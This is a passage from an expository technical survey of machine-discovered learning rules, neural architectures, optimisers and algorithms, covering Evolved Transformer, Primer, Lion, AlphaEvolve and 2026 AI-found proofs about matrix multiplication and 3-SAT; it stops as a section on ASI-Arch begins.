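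Every change to the rule was small. As in DARTS, each update shifted many weights slightly, using a gradient that measures the effect of each weight separately. Yet the process turned a random network into a rule that competes with the best human-designed ones, so a long series of local steps can end far from where it began. The gradient gave these steps a direction, which the random changes in Fisher's model lack.

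### Tests of the rule in 2026

Later tests by other researchers had more mixed results. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on six small tasks, and DQN had the higher average on four. On Breakout, DQN scored 9.2 and Disco103 scored 1.6, while on Qbert, Disco103 scored 874 and DQN scored 409. These agents trained for only 4 million steps, and on the Atari games they received the contents of the console's memory instead of pictures. Both conditions are very different from those the rule was meant for.

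*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined the rule's internal memory, which carries information from one update to the next. In a simple ball-catching game, agents still learned well when Luo multiplied every reward by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When the memory was reset after every update, they learned well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The rule the search found evidently uses its memory to handle very small rewards, which people usually handle with an explicit rescaling step.

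Luo also found that the test set-up explained why agents using Disco103 seemed to recover much better than those using DQN after the game's controls were switched. When both kinds of agent stored the same amount of past experience, the DQN agents recovered slightly better.

The rule also works in some settings unlike those it was discovered in. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used it to train pairs of agents that had to cooperate, which the original games did not involve. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a human-designed method for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

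Gaspard's main experiment was an attempt to remove one of the largest human contributions by replacing the 103 hand-made games with 16 whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. A screening step first discarded candidates that were too easy or impossible to learn. The new rule beat its own untrained version on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. DQN beat it on 25 of them, but this discovery run used about 1/150 as much experience as Disco57's.

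## Searches that started from human designs: Evolved Transformer, Primer and Lion

The einspace searches did much better when they started from a ResNet than from scratch. Between 2019 and 2023, Google researchers had already run three searches that started from two of the most widely used human designs in the field. These were the Transformer, which underlies most language models, and AdamW, a standard rule for training them. Quoc Le was an author of all three searches.

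### What a Transformer block does

A Transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and a stack of blocks then updates these lists. Each block has two parts.

Attention carries information between tokens. Three linear layers, known as projections, compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The block multiplies each query by all the keys to get scores, converts the scores into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions. With all the queries in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the result is

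softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where d is the length of a key. Softmax is the formula that DARTS uses to turn its α values into shares. Most models run several smaller copies of this calculation, called heads, side by side.

The feed-forward network then processes each token separately:

W₂ · max(0, W₁x).

The first matrix, W₁, lengthens the token's list of numbers, often by a factor of four. The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, and W₂ shortens the list again. A skip connection runs past each part, and normalisation keeps the numbers in a reasonable range. Translation models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Most current language models have only a decoder.

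### Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) searched for a better translation network. It adapted the NASNet search space so that it could represent the Transformer exactly, then put the Transformer in the first population. The space had about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ designs, each with 156 settings. The program made each new candidate by giving every setting of a parent design a 2.5% chance of changing, so about four settings changed at a time, compared with only one in AmoebaNet's evolution.

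Training one candidate fully took ten hours on one of Google's chips, and So and colleagues could not find a smaller proxy task that predicted the final quality well. They therefore gave long training only to promising candidates:

1. Train the first 5,000 candidates for 60,000 steps each, then set a hurdle at the population's average score.
2. Train each of the next 5,000 for 60,000 steps. Those that beat the hurdle get 60,000 more.
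3. Set a second hurdle at the average score of the candidates with the longest training. In the last 5,000, those that beat both hurdles get a further 120,000 steps.

More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not pass the first hurdle. The search used 979 million training steps, whereas training every candidate for 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion.

In smaller test searches, the warm start mattered far more than the hurdles. The Transformer had a perplexity of 4.75 on held-out translations. Searches that started from it averaged 4.50 with hurdles and 4.53 with a fixed 30,000 steps per candidate. Searches with hurdles but a random starting population averaged 5.23, worse than the Transformer. The tests did not include plain random search, but it would almost certainly have failed too, since even evolution could not match the Transformer from a random start.

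In the encoder, the winning design replaced attention and the feed-forward network in every other Transformer layer with a gated linear unit, which multiplies one set of features by another, and wide convolutions on parallel branches. The layers in between stayed almost the same. People had put all of these components into the search space.

David So and colleagues trained both designs 10 to 15 times at each of five sizes. They measured the quality of English–German translation with BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

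| Weights in the Transformer | Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 21.3 | 22.0 | 0.7 |
| 46 million | 27.3 | 27.7 | 0.4 |
| 61 million | 27.7 | 28.2 | 0.5 |
| 125 million | 28.5 | 28.9 | 0.4 |
| 210 million | 28.8 | 29.0 | 0.2 |

The evolved networks had 3% to 5% more weights. The gain was smallest for the largest network, where So and colleagues suspected overfitting. A deeper, narrower version did better, and with other refinements it set a record of 29.8, just above the best human design's 29.7.

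Cheaper searches soon did about as well. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search at up to $150,000. It reports that a DARTS-style search costing about $1,250 did slightly better in three of four runs. In *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a random search among parts of one large, jointly trained Transformer reached a BLEU score of 29.7. The search spaces and training differed, so these comparisons are not controlled, but the results make the evolutionary search's record weak evidence for its search strategy.

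### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched at a lower level. Its candidates were programs for one decoder block, built from 39 operations such as adding, squaring, multiplying matrices and convolution. Attention was not one of the operations, so a program had to build it from them. Each candidate trained for a fixed amount of computing time, and its score was its perplexity on a standard collection of news sentences. A change that doubled the time per step could therefore improve the score if the network learned three times as much from each step.

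The search again started from the Transformer, because few programs in the search space were usable. About 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search tried about 25,000 candidates, usually making one small edit at a time, such as inserting, deleting or swapping instructions.

The winning program had 53 instructions, compared with 37 for the Transformer. Some had no useful effect, such as multiplying values by −1.12. So and colleagues added each change separately to an ordinary Transformer and removed each one separately from the winner, in two different codebases. Sharing weights between queries and keys usually did harm, and a much wider feed-forward layer helped only small models. They recommended two changes:

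- **Squared ReLU.** The feed-forward network uses max(0, x)² instead of max(0, x).
- **A small convolution after the attention projections.** Each number in a token's query becomes a weighted sum of that number and its counterparts in the two preceding tokens, a₀qₜ + a₁qₜ₋₁ + a₂qₜ₋₂. Keys and values get the same treatment.

Primer-EZ, a Transformer with only these two changes, performed about as well as the full Primer. The next table shows how many times Primer's computation the comparison network needed to reach the same quality.

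| Weights | Comparison network | Computation needed, relative to Primer |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Original Transformer | 1.7 to 2.1 times |
| 110 million | Original Transformer | 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| 537 million | T5, Google's published design | 4.2 times |
| 537 million | T5 with human improvements | 2 times |
| 1.9 billion | Transformer similar to a small GPT-3 | 3 times |

These figures do not show that the saving grows with model size, because the comparison networks and training lengths differ. So and colleagues explain that the saving at a fixed size grows with longer training, because the baseline's progress flattens out, and that anyone could inflate the saving by training the baseline for too long. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the saving was a roughly constant factor.

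Human improvements accounted for part of Primer's gain over the original Transformer. The strengthened baseline used SwiGLU, a human-designed feed-forward network that multiplies two sets of features together, and a simpler normalisation. At 110 million weights, Primer reached the original Transformer's quality on a large collection of web text with only about 14% less computation than this baseline. In models trained to fill in missing words, Primer and the baseline were about equal.

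### How few modifications carry over

Human proposals also often disappoint in new settings. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to a plain Transformer with 223 million weights. They used one codebase and did not retune the training for each change. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were small (such as replacing ReLU with another activation function), added weights or computation, or were first developed in the same codebase.

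Narang and colleagues considered whether their implementation was to blame. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code for it, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, and none matched the plain Transformer.

The Evolved Transformer was among the designs that did not clearly help. It ran 12% fewer training steps per second than the plain Transformer. Its final loss was slightly worse, at 1.863 against 1.838, and its translation score was almost the same, at 26.58 against 26.62. It did better on a set of language-understanding tests but far worse at summarising. The Primer experiments help explain why it had looked more promising in the 2019 search, which limited the number of training steps rather than the computing time. On web text, the Evolved Transformer beat the plain Transformer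 after the same number of steps, but its steps were slower, and it needed slightly more computation to reach the same quality.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2021 study with 19 newer modifications and larger models. They count about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 changes in the earlier study. In their own tests at 1.2 billion weights, only two changes clearly helped after they corrected for the number of tests, and one of those made training fail at 3 billion weights.

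Squared ReLU was one of the 19. It raised average accuracy on 12 tests from 48.3% to 48.8% at 1.2 billion weights, and from 49.9% to 50.8% at 3 billion. The first gain could be due to chance, given how many changes Zhao and colleagues tested, and the second comes from one run of each network. Their baseline used SwiGLU, the best human alternative, so squared ReLU did at least about as well as that. They did not test Primer's convolution.

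Neither of Primer's changes became standard. Zhao and colleagues took as their baseline the usual design of open language models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, which uses SwiGLU and doesn't include Primer's convolution. One machine-found part did become common. SwiGLU contains Swish, an activation function that Google researchers found with a separate automated search in 2017, although people had independently proposed the same function.

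### Lion

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better one. They wrote each candidate as a short program, as in AutoML-Zero, but gave it the gradient as an input and started the search from AdamW. A program could use any of 45 mathematical functions and store two running quantities between steps, as AdamW does.

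Evolution changed one statement at a time. Like AutoML-Zero, the search allowed statements with no effect, and these made up about 70% of all statements by the end of a run.

Random search tried more than two million programs, and the best was still much worse than AdamW on a low-compute task. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave four times as much computation as evolution used to random search and to a search that could change only AdamW's constants. Evolution clearly beat both, so its gain on these tasks came from more than tuning. The full effort took about 3,000 chip-days. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls this kind of search inefficient, since one run needed about 30,000 evaluations even with a warm start.

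Each evaluation took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Programs often kept improving on the small tasks after they had started getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. In half of 50 runs, this began early in the search. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the original went on to one 100 times larger.

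The program that came out of the funnel still needed work by hand. Its central lines, in ordinary notation, were:

```
m = 0.899 v + 0.101 g
v = 1.109 m − 0.109 g
update = m / √(m²)
```

Here g is the gradient. Dividing m by √(m²) leaves only the sign of m, +1 or −1. Substituting the first line into the second gives v = 0.997v + 0.003g, so one running average is enough. Chen and colleagues rounded 0.899 and 1.109 to 0.9 and 1.1, which changes the average to 0.99v + 0.01g and shortens the period it covers from roughly 330 steps to 100. They also removed a clipping step and an arcsine, without affecting quality, and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program never used.

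They named the result Lion. In the comparison below, w is a weight, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The comparison omits two minor corrections in AdamW.

```
AdamW                         Lion
m = 0.9 m + 0.1 g             u = sign(0.9 m + 0.1 g)
v = 0.999 v + 0.001 g²        m = 0.99 m + 0.01 g
u = m / √v
w = w − η (u + λ w)           w = w − η (u + λ w)
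```

AdamW takes smaller steps for a weight whose gradient keeps changing direction, while Lion moves every weight by the same amount, apart from weight decay. Lion also stores one running average instead of two, so one vision transformer that needed 16 chips with AdamW needed 8 with Lion.

The largest gains were on images. Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, though the gain fell to 0.7 points when training used heavily altered pictures. The gain for ResNet-50 was only 0.1 points. Lion cut the computation for pretraining on a very large image collection by a factor of up to five, and for training an image generator by a factor of up to 2.3. Without training on ImageNet's labels, a large model that matches pictures with text scored 88.3% on ImageNet with Lion, up from 85.7% with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam.

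Lion's results on language were weaker. It trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW on two small text collections. But on a much larger collection, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, it did no better than Adafactor in perplexity and only slightly better on later tests. Chen and colleagues regard perplexity as arguably the more reliable measure. They expect no benefit from Lion when each training batch has fewer than 64 examples. Google used Lion in production to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

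Another evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates like Lion's, but its winning optimiser kept Adam's adaptive terms. The search scored optimisers on runs of only 500 steps, so it is weak evidence about long training. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the abrupt switch between +1 and −1 in Lion's updates can stop some models from converging. A later variant, RLion, uses the smoother arctangent function instead.

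### How far the winners moved from their starting designs

| Winner | Size of the change from the starting design | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | About half of each encoder cell, plus the lower part of each decoder cell | Four: wide convolutions, gated linear units, parallel branches, Swish |
| Primer | From 37 instructions to 53 | Two: squared ReLU, small convolutions |
| Lion | From 9 statements to 12, then 6 after simplification by people | Two: sign updates, separate averages for the update and the memory |

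The Evolved Transformer moved furthest from its starting design, and its advantage held up worst in other settings. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits Narang and colleagues' finding that small changes transfer best.

Primer's two changes were local steps. Each helped an ordinary Transformer on its own, and the convolution alone gave a 1.76-fold saving in one codebase. Squaring takes one extra instruction, and the convolution could also have come from one edit, because a program can reuse the same subroutine for queries, keys and values.

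Lion's two changes depended more on each other. Chen and colleagues tested simpler sign-based rules that used the same average for the update and the memory. They also tested NAdam, a human-designed optimiser that gives the newest gradient extra weight in the update, as Lion does, but does not take the sign. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for two vision transformers.

| Optimiser | Smaller network | Larger network |
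|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| NAdam | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| Sign of one average (better of two settings) | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Lion | 79.5% | 80.8% |

Taking the sign of one average made AdamW's results worse, and NAdam's extra weight on the newest gradient changed little. Lion, which combines the two ideas, was clearly better. This is the closest any of the three searches came to a coordinated change, though NAdam only approximates Lion's second change.

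Even so, a search making one change at a time could probably have reached Lion. It could have changed the averages first, with little or no loss of performance, and then introduced the sign. In AdamW's program, introducing the sign takes two small edits. The first adds a line that computes m², which has no effect at first, and the second takes the square root of that line's result instead of v. Both ideas also had human precedents. Optimisers had used the sign of the gradient since at least 1993, and signSGD, from 2018, had a version with a running average. Chen and colleagues say Lion differs from these earlier rules mainly in treating the update and the memory separately.

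## Algorithms for computing problems: from program search to the results of 2026

The only way to score an optimiser such as Lion is to train networks with it, which is slow and gives noisy results. A method for multiplying matrices is easier to judge, because a program can check exactly whether it is correct and count its steps. Google DeepMind published its first large search for such methods in 2022. In October and November 2026, language models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved new results about how fast computers can solve several basic problems, often contradicting what most experts had believed.

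### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4-by-4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Saving one more is useful because the entries can themselves be large blocks. If k multiplications are enough for the 4-by-4 case, n-by-n matrices can be multiplied by repeated splitting in about n^(log₄ k) steps, which is n^2.807 for k = 49 and n^2.792 for k = 48.

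AlphaTensor, which Fawzi and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2022, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that encodes the matrix product. In each move, the player picks three lists of numbers, multiplies them together into an array and subtracts that array from the board. Each move represents one multiplication, and if the board reaches all zeros, the moves together give a correct method. A neural network proposes moves, a tree search looks ahead, and finished games become training data for the network. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, the 4-by-4 game has about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) possible moves at each turn. AlphaTensor found a solution with 47 moves in that arithmetic, but none with fewer than 49 for ordinary numbers.

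In 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which replaced the game with code evolution, in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic scorer selects among them. People supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change and write the scorer. The system picks a parent program and a few other good ones from its archive and gives them to the language model, which proposes edits. It then runs the edited program, scores it and stores the result.

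Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, describe an open-source system of the same kind. Its refinement step picks parents with probability inversely proportional to their rank. In a population of ten, the best program has a 34% chance of being picked and the worst about 3%. Several populations evolve side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs.

To look for better ways to multiply 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaEvolve improved a standard program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It made 15 successive edits to parts such as the optimiser, the starting values and the error measure, with a score at each step. The improved program found a method that uses 48 multiplications for complex numbers, the first to use fewer than 49 in that setting.

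AlphaEvolve also improved Google's own systems. One evolved function helps assign jobs to machines in a data centre so that machines do not run out of memory while their processors stand idle. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. Another function chooses how to cut large matrices into tiles for a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a chip. It made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Gemini models wrote AlphaEvolve's edits, so this is a small case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors. Both savings are local tuning, because they came from better rules for choosing settings inside systems that people had designed.

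### Random draws from a language model

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much the evolutionary machinery helps on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each, a program outputs numbers and a checker turns them into a bound. For circle packing, the numbers are the positions and radii of 26 circles. The checker confirms that the circles fit in a unit square without overlapping, and the score is the sum of their radii.

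AlphaEvolve is not public, so they compared three other methods. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompts, and each had $20 per problem:

- **ShinkaEvolve** is an open-source code-evolution system from the company Sakana AI. It ran for 500 to 800 rounds.
- **Independent draws.** The model answers the same prompt up to 2,000 times, and the best program wins. Gideoni and colleagues call this random sampling, but by Lindauer and Hutter's definitions it is random search.
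- **Sequential draws.** The model writes 20 programs. For the next 20, the prompt also includes three working programs from the previous batch, picked at random, with their scores. After ten batches the process starts afresh.

The table gives the best bound that each method found. An arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent draws | Sequential draws |
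|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
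| Distance ratio of 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent draws matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential draws did so on six. These counts are noisy because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem. Sequential draws also improved on the best result from before AlphaEvolve on four problems, for $20 each. AlphaEvolve improved on that earlier best on all nine, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. The cheap methods did worst on the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. All three methods ended far below the 592 spheres that people had already reached,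 which Gideoni and colleagues attribute to language models' tendency to build an answer directly instead of extending a known construction.

Restating a problem could help more than searching within the old statement. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves), and every suitable function gives an upper bound on an unknown constant. The old statement built the function from four terms, and search within it lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. In circle packing, narrowing the search space made results worse. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods found the same packing, with a score of 2.514.

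Hints from experts also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and suggestions such as placing larger circles near the centre. With this prompt, the system found its best known packing in all three runs. With a minimal prompt, it did so in one of three. Six runs are too few to measure the effect well, but they show that comparing two systems with different prompts can mislead. The simpler methods scored slightly lower with the hints.

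On ten harder optimisation tasks, each method wrote 50 programs, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. This is possibly because they write whole programs, while ShinkaEvolve often edits part of an existing one and can keep building on a poor program for a long time. Feedback mattered more in machine-learning competitions, where first drafts almost always crash. Even with a debugging step added, independent draws matched a specialised agent in only two of ten competitions, while sequential draws matched it in six.

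Assumpção and colleagues give more credit to the search machinery. Their system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problem instances under matched conditions, and they report that its results depend on several components working together. Those comparisons were all between evolutionary systems, so they don't show how well independent draws would have done. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, even at budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

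The NAS audits had also found that the search space mattered more than the strategy, but their random draws were blind picks from narrow spaces of good architectures that people had written. Blind draws of whole programs are almost always worthless, as in AutoML-Zero. In Gideoni and colleagues' test, however, up to 2,000 draws from Gemini were enough to improve on the best earlier bounds for two research problems. Training had already made the model likely to write sensible programs, which leaves less for evolution to add. Strong results from random draws are therefore weak evidence against language models as designers, although they do count against the elaborate systems built around them.

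### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The exponent ω is the smallest number such that n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω steps. It is at least 2 because the answer has n² entries, and Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Before 2026, decades of work had lowered the upper bound to 2.371339, most recently through refinements of the laser method. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications correspond to an exponent of 2.792, so they did not lower that bound.

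In late September 2026 OpenAI's models produced a proof that ω is below 2.258, and on October 2 OpenAI released one that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains the second proof, which builds matrix products out of polynomial products because these need few multiplications. Multiplying two polynomials with three coefficients each takes nine multiplications term by term. But their product has only five coefficients, so five multiplications are enough if we evaluate both polynomials at five fixed points, multiply the pairs of values and work back to the coefficients. In general, polynomials with a and b coefficients need a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab.

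Multiplying a polynomial by a single number is the same calculation as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number, which is a very simple matrix product. The proof therefore starts with many polynomial products that share one factor f, of length a, and breaks them down until only such simple pieces remain. It uses two splitting moves:

- Two products of f with polynomials of length b can do the work of one with length b + 1 and one with length b − 1.
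- One product of f with a polynomial of length 3b + a − 1 can do the work of three with length b. The lowest and highest coefficients give two of them in the obvious way. The third, with the roles of one input and the output exchanged, fits in between.

The pieces still share f, so a third move separates them, using up part of another polynomial product. Many of these moves, combined in the right proportions, produce ordinary square matrix products in about n^2.25 steps. The same method can multiply an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one in little more than n⁴ steps, roughly the number needed to write down the answer.

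People then reworked the proof. According to Maier, Rafael Pass gave an independent constructive proof and Houxi Lü extended the key step to more number systems. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) added an explicit algorithm. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every field (a number system with ordinary division). They also proved that no combination of these moves can bring the exponent below 9/4.

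On November 24 OpenAI released a model-written proof that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Earlier lower bounds were multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and so did not raise the exponent above 2. The new bound is n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which exceeds 2.5n² once n passes about 600. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and repeated shrinking would eventually go below it, so the faster method cannot exist.

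### 3-SAT in less than exponential time

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, called clauses, on n variables that are each true or false. Each clause involves three variables, for example "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers widely believed it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

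OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions in about

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps for some constant C. The exponent still grows with n, but ever more slowly than n itself.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the central idea of Anthropic's version. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every setting of its strings. Multiplying the K table entries for each setting of the whole network and adding up the results gives the number of solutions. With S bits in total, brute force takes 2^S steps.

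Both nodes of a pair must use the same string, which makes the problem difficult. The algorithm replaces a large product of these "same string" tests with an exact sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the method recursively to the merged network. Each additional level of recursion squares K, the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, which is 1/√2 in the version Majdoddin analyses. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time.

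Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or perhaps 10 million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. According to Zhang's *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (2026), OpenAI's model found its refutation the same day, and a version for the proof checker Lean followed a day later. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites an "elementary refutation" by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

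None of these algorithms has any practical use. Majdoddin calculated that, for counting the solutions of formulas with one clause per variable, the original version of Anthropic's algorithm beats the best known methods only above about 2^33,858 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, on any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every assignment.

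Majdoddin then lowered the 2^33,858 to about 2^420 with the help of Claude models. Most of the changes were local, such as smaller groups, tighter constants and a better way to handle the smallest cases. He also proved that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in the class that contains all the known constructions of this kind can win below about 2^6,000 variables, however its constants are tuned. Getting below that would take a different kind of component, which nobody has built yet.

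The result also leaves most related questions open. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling-salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker hypothesis, which excludes only running times such as 2^(n^0.99), can still support many results about how hard problems are to solve.

### Sums and shortest paths

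3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The best methods took about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, and earlier improvements had saved only factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) publishes a two-year-old draft on why people believed that no method could lower either exponent. The main reason was that many people had tried and failed. Each problem was also tied to 15 to 20 others that would all become faster together. That is much weaker evidence than there is for P ≠ NP, where one fast method would speed up every problem in a vast class. By the time the draft appeared in November 2026, new proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic had made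 it out of date.

### Were these non-local jumps?

The 9/4 algorithm has a strong claim to meeting both criteria. It introduced a new principle, deriving its bound from polynomial products, whereas earlier bounds came from the laser method. Its parts also depend on one another. Efficient polynomial multiplication does not by itself multiply matrices, the splitting moves leave products that still share a factor, and the separating move is useless without products to separate. However, people had already supplied much of the mathematics. Amanov and colleagues trace the framework to Strassen's work of the 1980s and the rule for combining separate matrix products to a 1981 theorem by Schönhage.

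The 3-SAT algorithm drew on distant areas too. Anthropic's reference list includes several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and Majdoddin uses a related identity in a version with only four nodes. In that version, one level of the method already slightly beats the older approaches on the network problem. Small cases could therefore encourage a mathematician or a model, even though the algorithm loses to brute force on every 3-SAT formula that a computer could hold. A search like AlphaEvolve's, which runs programs and keeps the fast ones, would have rejected every version of the algorithm, because measured speed would have shown no partial progress. The model found it by reasoning about formulas of every size at once.

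Some of these results may have been hard to find partly because experts believed they were impossible. Experts found short proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false within days of learning that it was, after 27 years in which few had reason to look for one. A model can find such a result without unusual insight if it spends effort on a possibility that seems unlikely. This explanation also fits 3SUM, where the old belief rested mostly on failed attempts. It fits the 9/4 algorithm less well, because people had been trying to lower that exponent for decades.

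The published accounts give little detail about how the models reached these ideas. Fourteen million tokens leave room for thousands of failed attempts and small corrections, so what looks like one leap between two papers may have been a long series of local steps in the model's working. The successes are also a selected sample. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, and Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it received. This record shows that models can make large jumps on some problems, but the odds of success on any particular problem are low. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He admits in the same post that less than five years earlier he had not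 foreseen that AI would find proofs at all.

A proof settles each of these problems for every n, an advantage that network design lacks. The search can't be misled by a proxy task or by noise that makes a lucky candidate look good, and Lean can check each step mechanically. In the 3-SAT case, OpenAI's model wrote the argument a day before the Lean version came, which suggests that the checker confirmed the idea but did not guide the search for it, whereas AlphaEvolve's scorer does guide its search. Checking still affected which results survived. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts in October, none of them formalised in Lean, after a sign error was found.

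## Language models that design new architectures

Since 2025, several teams have used language models to write candidate architectures as ordinary code, though a program still has to train each candidate to judge it. People no longer have to list the permitted operations, and the model can in principle add any mechanism it can program. The largest claims were for ASI-Arch, a system described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

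### How ASI-Arch works

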